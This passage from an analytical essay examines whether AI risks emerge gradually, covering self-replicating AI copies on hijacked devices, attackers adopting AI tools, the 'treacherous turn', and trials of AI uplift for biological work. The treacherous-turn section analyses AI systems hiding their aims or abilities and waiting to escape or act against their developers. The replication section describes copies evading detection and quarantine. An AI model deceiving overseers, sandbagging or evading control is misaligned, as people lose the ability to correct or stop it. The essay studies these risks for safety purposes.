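The critical size of 463 depends heavily on the assumed gain from cooperation. Halving that gain would raise the critical size to about 13,400, and doubling it would lower it to about 86. The model also assumes that agents divide the work efficiently and that larger groups are no easier to detect. At 10,000 agents, a loss rate a little over 40% higher would bring R back to 1. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not claim that current systems are near any such threshold. The theory is still a good reason to test groups of several sizes before trusting a result from a small one.

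### A surviving population, large or small

Kinniment and colleagues worry that it would be hard to put a limit on what an uncontrolled population might do. Thousands or millions of copies might run for years, and they could use their resources to make more copies, fine-tune themselves, or possibly train better successors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that natural selection would favour copies that evade detection or make money efficiently. The population could become more dangerous after its release even if AI companies stopped making progress.

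William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic tested a simple form of such adaptation. They had an AI model install another model on unfamiliar machines and leave its successors notes about what had worked. The success rate rose from 45% in the first round to 84% in later ones, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If R rose in the same proportion, an R of 0.6 would reach 1.1, provided the population did not die out first. Defenders might therefore find that R is well below 1 in a new outbreak, only for it to rise above 1 a few generations later.

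*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) estimates that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices such as cheap television boxes. No one could shut them off from a central point. Growth might be slow, with a doubling time of days. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that Anthropic's tests removed some security measures and did not demonstrate spread through commercial data centres.

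Even a population that survives may not be powerful. Zhou and Freeman considered two million hijacked devices, roughly the size of Kimwolf, a real *botnet* (a network of hijacked machines). Fifteen television boxes together can run one copy of a mid-sized model, so the network could run about 133,000 copies. But *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), puts the network's computing power at only about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, far less than that of a modern data centre. Such a network could still attack websites or send spam, as ordinary botnets do, but it would be poorly suited to training a more advanced AI.

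Growth also slows as a population uses up its easy targets. When a share *f* of the vulnerable devices already host a copy, only 1 − *f* of new attempts can land on an uninfected device. If cleaned devices can be reinfected, the population levels off where R(1 − *f*) = 1, so *f* = 1 − 1/R. The population would hold a third of the vulnerable devices at R = 1.5, and only 9% at R = 1.1. With two million vulnerable devices, 9% means about 12,000 copies with the power of fewer than four H100 chips.

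For AI copies, R = 1 is the threshold for persistence, but not necessarily for harm. A population just above it may be a lasting nuisance, and it would give institutions something to study. The outcome is much worse if R is far above 1 from the beginning or if the copies reach better hardware. Zhou and Freeman, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, also consider a model that breaches data centres rapidly. Slow growth would allow time to respond. At a doubling time of five days, a single copy would take about twelve weeks to become 133,000. Such an outbreak need not follow any smaller incident, but it would still start small, and how much that helps depends on how soon somebody notices.

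### Contagious and non-contagious weapons

For disease, the threshold is much closer to a harm threshold. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an attacker who wants to infect twice as many people has to expose about twice as many. The amount of material the attacker can make and how well it disperses limit the number of victims. A contagious agent such as smallpox can infect people the attacker never exposed.

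In the simplest epidemic model, everyone is susceptible, people mix evenly, and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, is then the solution of

*z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*)

The same equation gives an outbreak's chance of never dying out, so the percentages are the same. Suppose a release infects ten people in a city of one million. If the agent is not contagious, there are ten cases. At R = 0.9 there are about 100. At R = 1.1, an outbreak that takes hold infects about 176,000 people, and at R = 2 it infects almost 800,000. Doubling the number of people initially infected doubles the total at R = 0.9 but barely changes it at R = 2.

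An attacker with a contagious agent therefore does not need to produce large quantities or reach a crowd, so help with formulation and delivery matters less than help with obtaining the agent. AI could greatly increase the harm from an attack by making a contagious agent available to someone who would otherwise have used a non-contagious one or not attacked at all. However, nature and human behaviour determine R for a known disease, and no improvement in AI is needed to raise it. As AI improves, the yearly chance of such an attack could rise gradually, as in Righetti's estimates, even though each successful attack would do enormous harm.

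Smaller attacks with non-contagious agents might come first. They would reveal something about the attackers' laboratory skills and intentions, but nothing about how far a contagious disease would spread. Failed releases of a contagious agent would be more informative, if doctors recognised them. If a release infects one person and R = 1.5, the outbreak has a 42% chance of dying out, usually after so few cases that doctors might not test for an unusual cause. If it infects ten people, that chance falls to about one in 6,000.

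New agents may give more warning than known ones. If Montague is right that nobody can predict how a new agent will spread without enormous real-world tests, an attacker would have to guess at its R, and some of the agents released would presumably have an R below 1 and die out. An attacker who obtains a known contagious disease already knows that it spreads.

### How defenders can lower R

To stop growth, defenders have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the new infections or copies. That is a third when R is 1.5 and two-thirds when R is 3. Several partial measures can together be enough, because each one multiplies R by a fraction.

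Health authorities can slow a contagious disease by vaccinating people, tracing and isolating cases, and cleaning the air in crowded buildings. These measures help even if they don't bring R below 1. In the simple epidemic model, cutting R from 1.5 to 1.2 reduces the share of people infected from 58% to 31%. A non-contagious agent doesn't spread from person to person, so defenders have to stop the release, limit exposure, or treat the people exposed.

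Banks and cloud companies can reduce AI copies' income by checking identities, and governments can require manufacturers to make devices harder to hijack, as the UK has done by banning default passwords. Developers can protect their weights and, as Crawley and Tanaka recommend, increase the number of agents gradually while measuring whether larger groups spread better. Internet providers can shorten the copies' lifetime by isolating infected customers. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that such quarantines removed 92% of infections with Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, in 14 days.

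That is about a sixth of the remaining infections each day. The same rate of removal would shrink an AI botnet that otherwise doubled every five days, but one that doubled every three days would keep growing, though more slowly. The comparison may overstate how well defenders would do against AI, because Mirai's code could not rewrite itself to avoid quarantine. The Anthropic researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to such measures, so they recommend both making it harder for replicators to spread and preparing for ones that never completely disappear.

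## Attackers and AI systems that wait until they can succeed

In the 32-step break-in, people made ten attempts a year no matter how poor their chances were. Real criminals, and anyone else with something to lose by failing, can wait until they expect to succeed. If they do, the early failures that would have warned investigators never happen, and harm can start abruptly even though the chance of success has risen smoothly.

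If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the average number of failures before the first success is

(1 − *p*) / *p*

With the second generation of the agent, which succeeds 3.4% of the time, attackers would fail about 28 times before one succeeded. If they all waited for the third generation, at 19%, they would fail about four times first. If they waited for the fourth, at 44%, they would fail only about once.

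The more an attacker would lose by failing, the longer it makes sense to wait. Someone who would lose as much from being arrested as they would gain from succeeding should want better than even odds of success before trying. A person who doesn't fear prison, or who overrates the AI tool, will try sooner. Caution therefore reduces the number of failed attempts but is unlikely to prevent them all.

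### When AI beats the alternatives

Many attackers already have methods that work, so they have no reason to use AI until it works better or costs less. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt a fraud once a year, and 100 of them succeed. None of them would switch to an AI tool that succeeds 8% of the time. When the next version succeeds 12% of the time, they all switch, and successful AI-enabled frauds jump from zero to 120 a year.

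However, total fraud rises only from 100 to 120. When AI first matches the old method, it gives these criminals no uplift, and just past that point the uplift is still small. A sudden rise in AI-enabled crime can therefore come mostly from criminals switching tools.

The outcome is worse if the tool also brings in people who had no workable method before. Suppose another 5,000 people would commit the fraud if they had at least a 10% chance of success, but lack the skill to do it without a tool. With the 12% tool, 600 of them succeed, and total successes rise from 100 to 720. How suddenly harm could rise depends more on the number of people waiting for a usable tool than on the number who might switch to it.

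### How fast tractors replaced horses

The replacement of horses by engines is a popular illustration of such a switch. According to Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, engines improved steadily for two centuries after 1700, and horses were unaffected for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

The farm census shows a slower decline. According to the US Department of Agriculture's table *Horses and Mules*, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell 60% between 1930 and 1950, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million. The decline had begun earlier and continued until at least 1959, when 3 million were left, 88% fewer than the 25.2 million in 1920. The 90% figure doesn't fit the farm animals, though the census leaves out horses in towns.

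A new kind of engine replaced the horse, rather than an existing kind that gradually improved. The number of horses and mules on farms rose almost sixfold between 1840 and 1920, well into the age of steam. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that canals and other inventions made horses more productive, and that when railways took over some of their work, people found new work for them. Horse numbers collapsed only after the arrival of the internal combustion engine, which could replace horses at almost everything. As late as 1915, a booklet advertising tractors told farmers that they would always need some horses.

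But the number of animals is a poor guide to when farmers switched, because many kept horses that they hardly used. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that two-thirds of the farms still working horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. His figures for machines and acreage make it possible to estimate how much of the work horses did:

| Task | Horse-drawn share of acreage, 1941 | Horse-drawn share of acreage, 1956 |
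|---|---|---|
| Planting corn and cotton | 79% | 9% |
| Mowing | 74% | 3% |
| Sowing grain with drills | 40% | 1% |

These estimates assume that farms with tractors used them for all such work, so they slightly understate how much of it horses did. But most planting and mowing still moved to tractors within 15 years, which fits Jones's account better than the animal counts do.

Anyone counting tractors could have seen the switch coming for twenty years, though. The farm news outlet Southeast AgNet (2026) calls the transition gradual and reports that the number of tractors on American farms grew from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954.

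Farmers also switched to tractors at different times. A 1943 study in the South, which Csorba cites, found that tractors cut operating costs by up to half for some kinds of work. Yet in 1954, 17% of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. A farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor and its implements. Attackers probably differ as much as farmers did in money, skill and existing methods. If so, those who gain most from switching to AI will cause harm with it first, and some of them may be caught.

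Attackers could still switch faster than farmers did, since they don't have to buy a machine. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study that found the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most careful ones. But the share of people using AI doesn't measure how much they use it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They add that AI has mostly helped professionals do their work and seldom replaced them.

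That difference matters for attackers too. If AI helps with parts of a job that people still do themselves, attackers' chance of success rises gradually and they don't switch at any single moment. A tool that does the whole job is more like the tractor, and makes a sudden switch more likely.

### The treacherous turn

Like the attacker, an AI system pursuing a goal its developers would not allow has a reason to wait. People will shut it down or retrain it if it acts too early, but it may achieve its goal if it behaves well until nobody can stop it.

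The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this change in behaviour the *treacherous turn* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, uses a scenario to illustrate his claim that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The scenario begins with ordinary accidents. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Newer systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent. When they let it out, disaster follows.

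Accidents caused by too little capability are not precursors to a catastrophe caused by a highly capable system with the wrong goal. They are worse than no warning because they lead people to conclude that the remedy is better AI, as in MIRI's plague example.

Bostrom did not think the system has to want to survive. It might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. Its earlier good behaviour can also be sincere. In one of his examples, an AI system aims to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by being helpful, so it helps. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. *Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, similarly suggests that a system may cooperate sincerely while it is weak because trading with others serves it best, then take what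 it wants once it is strong enough to gain more that way.

If the system's earlier behaviour was sincere, a search for deceit would have found nothing. But such a system might also give itself away, because unless it foresees that people will object, it will try the new method as soon as it thinks of it, even if it is too weak to succeed. Bostrom answers that it might hide the idea until it is strong enough, which again requires foresight and patience.

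MIRI's version of the argument can hold even if weak systems misbehave. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI models have already tried to escape, though only a small fraction of the time and in contrived laboratory settings. They expect later attempts to be more competent but to attract less attention, because people will have got used to them, until one attempt works. A regulator would then have a long list of feeble attempts that no longer worried anybody, rather than the record of good behaviour in Bostrom's version. That list would be far more useful than a record of good behaviour, provided somebody measures how far each attempt got and notices that they are getting further.

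### What waiting requires

Whether waiting makes sense for an AI system can be put as a simple comparison. Suppose that success is worth the same whenever it comes and that a failed attempt ends all hope of another. Let *p* be the system's chance of success now and *P* its chance at some later time. Let *s* be the chance that the system, or a successor with the same aims, will still exist by then. It does better to act now if

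*p* > *s* × *P*

If *P* and *s* are both 0.9, the system should wait unless its present chance of success is above 81%, so there would be few failures to learn from. If *s* is 0.1 instead, the system should act as soon as its chance passes 9%, and at that level there would be about ten failures for every success.

AI companies replace their models often, which lowers *s* for a model whose aims will not carry over to the next one. Such a model has little reason to wait, so frequent replacement makes early failures more likely. If aims do carry over, as in Bostrom's example of a system that accepts being shut down, both *s* and the value of waiting are high.

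The argument also requires the system to foresee that a failed attempt would get it shut down or retrained, and to judge *p* accurately. A system that has a 5% chance of success but believes it has a 90% chance will try, and will probably fail visibly. Finally, the system has to care about the distant future. If it values success next year at a tenth of success today, the right-hand side of the comparison falls to a tenth of its value, and the system should act much sooner.

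A system that lacks any of these traits may make a visible mistake. The agents that broke out of test environments in summer 2026 did not wait until they could avoid discovery, which suggests that current systems lack at least one trait.

### Trials in minor roles

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect faulty systems to fail in minor roles first. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

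Trials in minor roles work well against AI systems that misunderstand what people want, but much less well against systems that understand and wait. Suppose a company tries out 100 systems in ten minor roles each. Ninety are sound, five misread instructions and have a 50% chance of failing each role, and five behave well until they are powerful. Each misreading system has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten trials, so almost certainly none will be left. All five waiting systems pass, and their share of the remaining systems rises from 5% to 5.3%.

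Narayanan and Kapoor call deceit an engineering problem. They note that developers already test for it and can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and that better AI also makes deceit easier to detect. They would also rely on defences outside the system, such as better protection of critical infrastructure. The case against a treacherous turn depends more on these arguments than on trials in minor roles. Inspecting a system's internal workings could expose a deceitful system even if it behaves perfectly, provided the methods become good enough.

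A system can pass its tests and then fail in use even without any deception. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The example also partly supports their view, since doctors were still making the decisions when the failure came to light.

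The AI Futures Project doubts that organisations will be so careful about promotion. It points to Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owners briefly took it down, and after they restored it, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The project expects the most important early use of advanced AI to be inside the AI companies, where few rules stop researchers from using the latest model immediately. If that is right, a system could be helping to build its own successor after being tried only briefly in less important roles.

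### Systems that try too early

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism and agrees that developers may get only one try at controlling a system able to overpower humanity. But he argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. In particular, they can study weaker systems that change their behaviour to look trustworthy. Laboratory results of this kind could teach developers some of what a precursor incident would, though they are not incidents themselves.

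Christiano also doubts that a system could hide its full abilities while it waited. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and training selects against any system that holds back. He argues that before any system can do something catastrophic, others will have publicly done something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect warning of AI systems' abilities but a weaker reason to expect warning of their motives, because a system could perform as well as it can and behave well while still waiting for a chance to cause harm. Christiano grants that, past some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training.

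He is not confident that there will be a clear warning either. He thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving the problem of controlling AI. A system that was waiting until it could succeed would work well as a product until it acted, so commercial failures will not force companies to solve the problem.

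The best reason to expect early failures is that systems will differ. Some people are bad at lying or can't wait, so everyone knows that people lie. If AI systems vary similarly, the least patient or most overconfident will act first. Suppose ten systems have dangerous aims and each has a 20% chance of trying too early. If they are independent, there is an 89% chance of at least one early failure. If all ten are versions of the same model and are equally patient, the chance could be as low as 20%. A warning is therefore more likely when many systems are developed separately than when most descend from a few models, though there may also be more systems with dangerous aims.

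After an early failure, developers would also train later models not to repeat it. This training might correct the models' aims or merely make the models more cautious. Incidents would become less frequent either way, so observers could not tell from the decline which had happened.

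## Experiments on AI help with biological weapons

Researchers can estimate an attacker's chance of success without waiting for an attack. They give one group of people an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and ask both to do a task that resembles part of making a weapon. The difference between the groups' results is called the uplift. Each experiment measures uplift only for the models and users of its time, so anyone who wants to know whether a harm threshold is near has to repeat the same task with later models. Researchers have done this many times with written tests, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the one large laboratory trial.

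### Planning studies in 2023 and 2024

The first experiments tested only written plans. RAND, an American policy research institute, asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and had experts rate the plans. In January 2024, it reported that the chatbots had made no significant difference to the ratings. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares studies of this kind and gives RAND's result a p-value of 0.64. This means that if chatbots had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one RAND found would still occur almost two times in three.

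OpenAI published a larger study the same month, of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to a version of GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's first trial, with 30 experts, also showed no significant difference.

Those models are long out of date, and a good plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out. There were also trials of hands-on work, but they were very small. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

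### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

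Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no lessons in laboratory technique. For each task they received a goal and had to work out the method, equipment and materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

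Together the tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Three of them formed the core: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
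| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. With so few completions, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

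AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without AI, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how rare completions were, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

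Most specialists had expected AI to help more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. They forecast that 12% of the novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it, overestimating both the novices' ability and the models' usefulness. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

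### Two technologies with the same first result

One would expect a dangerous technology at an early stage to improve work on single tasks somewhat without increasing the number of completed sequences. Suppose an attack has six stages and a novice without AI has a 0.2 chance of success at each. The whole attack then succeeds about once in 16,000 attempts. If an AI model makes success at every stage 1.4 times as likely, the attack succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. The chance of success has risen more than sevenfold, but a trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly end with no completions in either, and would show only a modest gain at single stages. If three later models each bring the same gain again, the attack succeeds once in about 280 attempts, then once in 37, then once in five.

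Now suppose that later models never help more than the first one, perhaps because AI only helps people find instructions faster and everything else depends on laboratory practice. The chance then stays at one in 2,000. Even a carefully run trial of the first model would give the same result for both technologies, so it could not distinguish them.

In the actual trial, the sequence was shorter and completion was more common, so a large effect would probably have been visible. If AI had made success at each of the three core tasks 1.4 times as likely, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 18%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of about that size.

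The gains were uneven, however. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had finished the sequence. AI users were about 1.5 times as likely to succeed at virus production but 0.85 times as likely to succeed at DNA assembly. Multiplying these ratios gives about 1.3, close to the 1.32 that the researchers' statistical model gives for the core sequence as a whole. An effect that small would turn five completions into six or seven. A trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

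The results also support the warning against multiplying average chances. If success at virus production had been independent of success at DNA assembly, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the other group would have completed both. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, presumably because the same capable people succeeded at both.

The trial may overstate or understate the danger from a real attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They never had to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were easier than those an attacker would face. But a determined attacker could spend far longer than 156 hours, and could learn to use the models better than the participants, who had four hours of training. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues say that their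 results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The tacit knowledge barrier was lower than expected for growing cells, though many commentators took the study's result as proof of the barrier. Hong and colleagues had thought novices would find the task hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI managed it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so some of the practical skill that is hard to convey in text may be easy to learn from a video.

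DNA assembly, which had the lowest success rate of the core tasks in the AI group, went wrong for another reason. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, November 2026) used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to work out where each of the 77 AI users had dropped out. Sixty had requested materials, 33 of those used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt, 29 of the 33 also used the right method, and 12 of the 29 succeeded.

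The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because their requests included the right pieces, even though they also included several wrong ones. About one in five of them succeeded at the lab work, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle. On the new count, 41% of those who chose correctly succeeded at the lab work. Choosing the pieces is a computational problem that requires no manual skill, and it stopped nearly half of the people who reached that step.

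If all 60 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Even if it were right, at most 18% could have finished the sequence, because virus production would have become the bottleneck.

How suddenly the danger could grow depends largely on the kind of bottleneck. People take weeks or years to acquire manual skill, and a new AI model does little to speed that up. But when a developer releases a better model, a mistake in the old model's advice can disappear overnight for every user. Rodriguez and colleagues, of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they think later trials could find more uplift. Only another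 laboratory trial can show whether novices with correct advice would finish the work.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak, also disputes the barrier in general. It divides tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without supervision, and can learn to follow a procedure from start to finish within weeks or months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the easier skills, and they note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

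The distinction is useful, but the results for growing cells support it more than the results for virus production do. Only 12% of the internet group succeeded at virus production after eight weeks, using a stand-in that Active Site considers simpler to build than influenza. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. He and others emphasise the skill of understanding why an experiment failed and what to change, which Jia and colleagues also count as hard to learn. AI models have improved most measurably in this skill.

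### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and its partners built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, written so that an internet search will not answer them. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates scored 22.1% on average in their own specialities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October version, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in the spring of 2025. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models of 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists.

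Scores have therefore risen by roughly one or two percentage points a month, with no sudden jump. This is weak evidence that danger rises gradually, because an average over hundreds of questions will look smooth when the questions vary in difficulty and models learn to answer them at different times. A particular attack depends on solving a particular set of problems, and a model could become able to solve one of them between two releases while its overall score changed by only a few points.

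The average also can't show how much of a model's skill reaches the user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while o3, one of the models they could use, scored 43.8% by itself.

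Uplift could therefore grow without any new model, if people learned to ask better questions or someone built a tool that asked those questions for them. The study did not test bench skill, and it was small, with 57 participants, ten of whom answered most of the written questions. Models of the same period made novices four times as accurate on written questions in this study, but perhaps 1.4 times as successful at the bench in Active Site's trial.

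Righetti concludes that scores on the written tests can no longer rule out danger. When models scored below experts, a developer could cite the scores as evidence that a model was not dangerous, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. High scores do not establish danger either, as Active Site's trial showed.

### Anthropic's trials and the question of experts

AI companies run their own trials before they release a model and publish the results in a *system card*, which describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic has done this for several generations of models, and no other published work comes as close to measuring the same curve repeatedly. In 2025 it asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as people with only the internet, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Zhang and colleagues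 note that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Later system cards describe tests of people with more training. Biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group on a virus planning task. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those without it scored 0.37, a ratio of 1.7. The judges considered none of the plans fully workable.

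The participants and tasks changed between trials, and experts start from a higher level than novices, so the ratios of 2.53, 1.97 and 1.7 don't show that AI's help was shrinking. A maximum score also limits the ratio. If the control group scores 0.37 out of 1, even perfect answers from the AI group give a ratio of only 2.7. The share of plans that would work and the number of serious mistakes in the rest are more useful for judging whether AI's help grows suddenly or gradually, but they would be comparable between trials only if the task stayed the same.

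In June 2026, Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's policy threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's overall judgement of its own model, and no published laboratory trial has measured the effect. The warning is compatible with Active Site's null result in 2025, which concerned novices rather than well-resourced actors.

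Both could be right, even for the same model, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and repair a plan that is nearly good enough, while a novice may follow the wrong answer for two weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that how much AI helps may depend on the user's expertise. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the study had little chance of detecting such a difference.

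If AI helps experts first, harm would rise earlier and more gradually than trials with novices suggest. It would start with a small group, few of whom want to attack anyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Experts are also the hardest group to study, because they are expensive to recruit and their progress on a new problem is harder to judge than whether a beginner has kept cells alive. No published trial appears to have tested experts doing the physical laboratory work.

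### Tests of 2026 models

The models in Active Site's trial dated from the middle of 2025, and four new ones came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the faster written tests correctly. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading written test, and took four people more than a year, though he expects repeats to be quicker. He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. The results give later trials a baseline for measuring changes, such as a 15-percentage-point rise in completions due to AI.

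No such trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a study in which novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, using either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Because the sample was small and included one extreme result, Reflection concluded only that neither model materially helps novices.

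A comparison between two models can't establish even this. It may show which model helps more, a sensible question before releasing Beam, but it can't measure how much either adds to an ordinary internet search. The study included no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

OpenAI's newest tests focus less on whether AI can advise novices and more on whether it can do the work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes one test in which the model predicts which hypotheses will hold up in 21 unpublished experiments, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can complete on its own with harmless organisms. If laboratory robots do the pipetting, these tests are more relevant than trials of beginners. But a simulation includes only the failures its designers thought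 of, so it can miss undocumented reasons that real cultures die.

Most tests cover the design and production of a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of a biological attack is less well understood. A trial could therefore detect AI's help with laboratory work but miss its help with other stages of an attack, or find a laboratory bottleneck that a well-organised group could get around.

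This leaves a long gap in the laboratory evidence. In the earlier 32-step example, the chance of success rose from 1% to 50% in two or three generations of models. Developers have released at least that many since August 2025. If the models of that summer were just short of being able to help novices cause harm, a similar rise could have happened since then without appearing in any published laboratory trial. The available evidence is equally consistent with little change in what novices can do in a laboratory.

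### Models that design organisms

Chatbots learn mainly from text, while biological design models learn from the sequences and structures of genes and proteins and propose new ones. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks the net effect of chatbots on today's biological risk is relatively limited but that specialised models could change this. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported his view in September 2026, citing an analysis in the New York Times.

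In the most discussed example, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute in California used models trained on genetic sequences to design entire genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria. The work appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in the journal *Science* in 2026.

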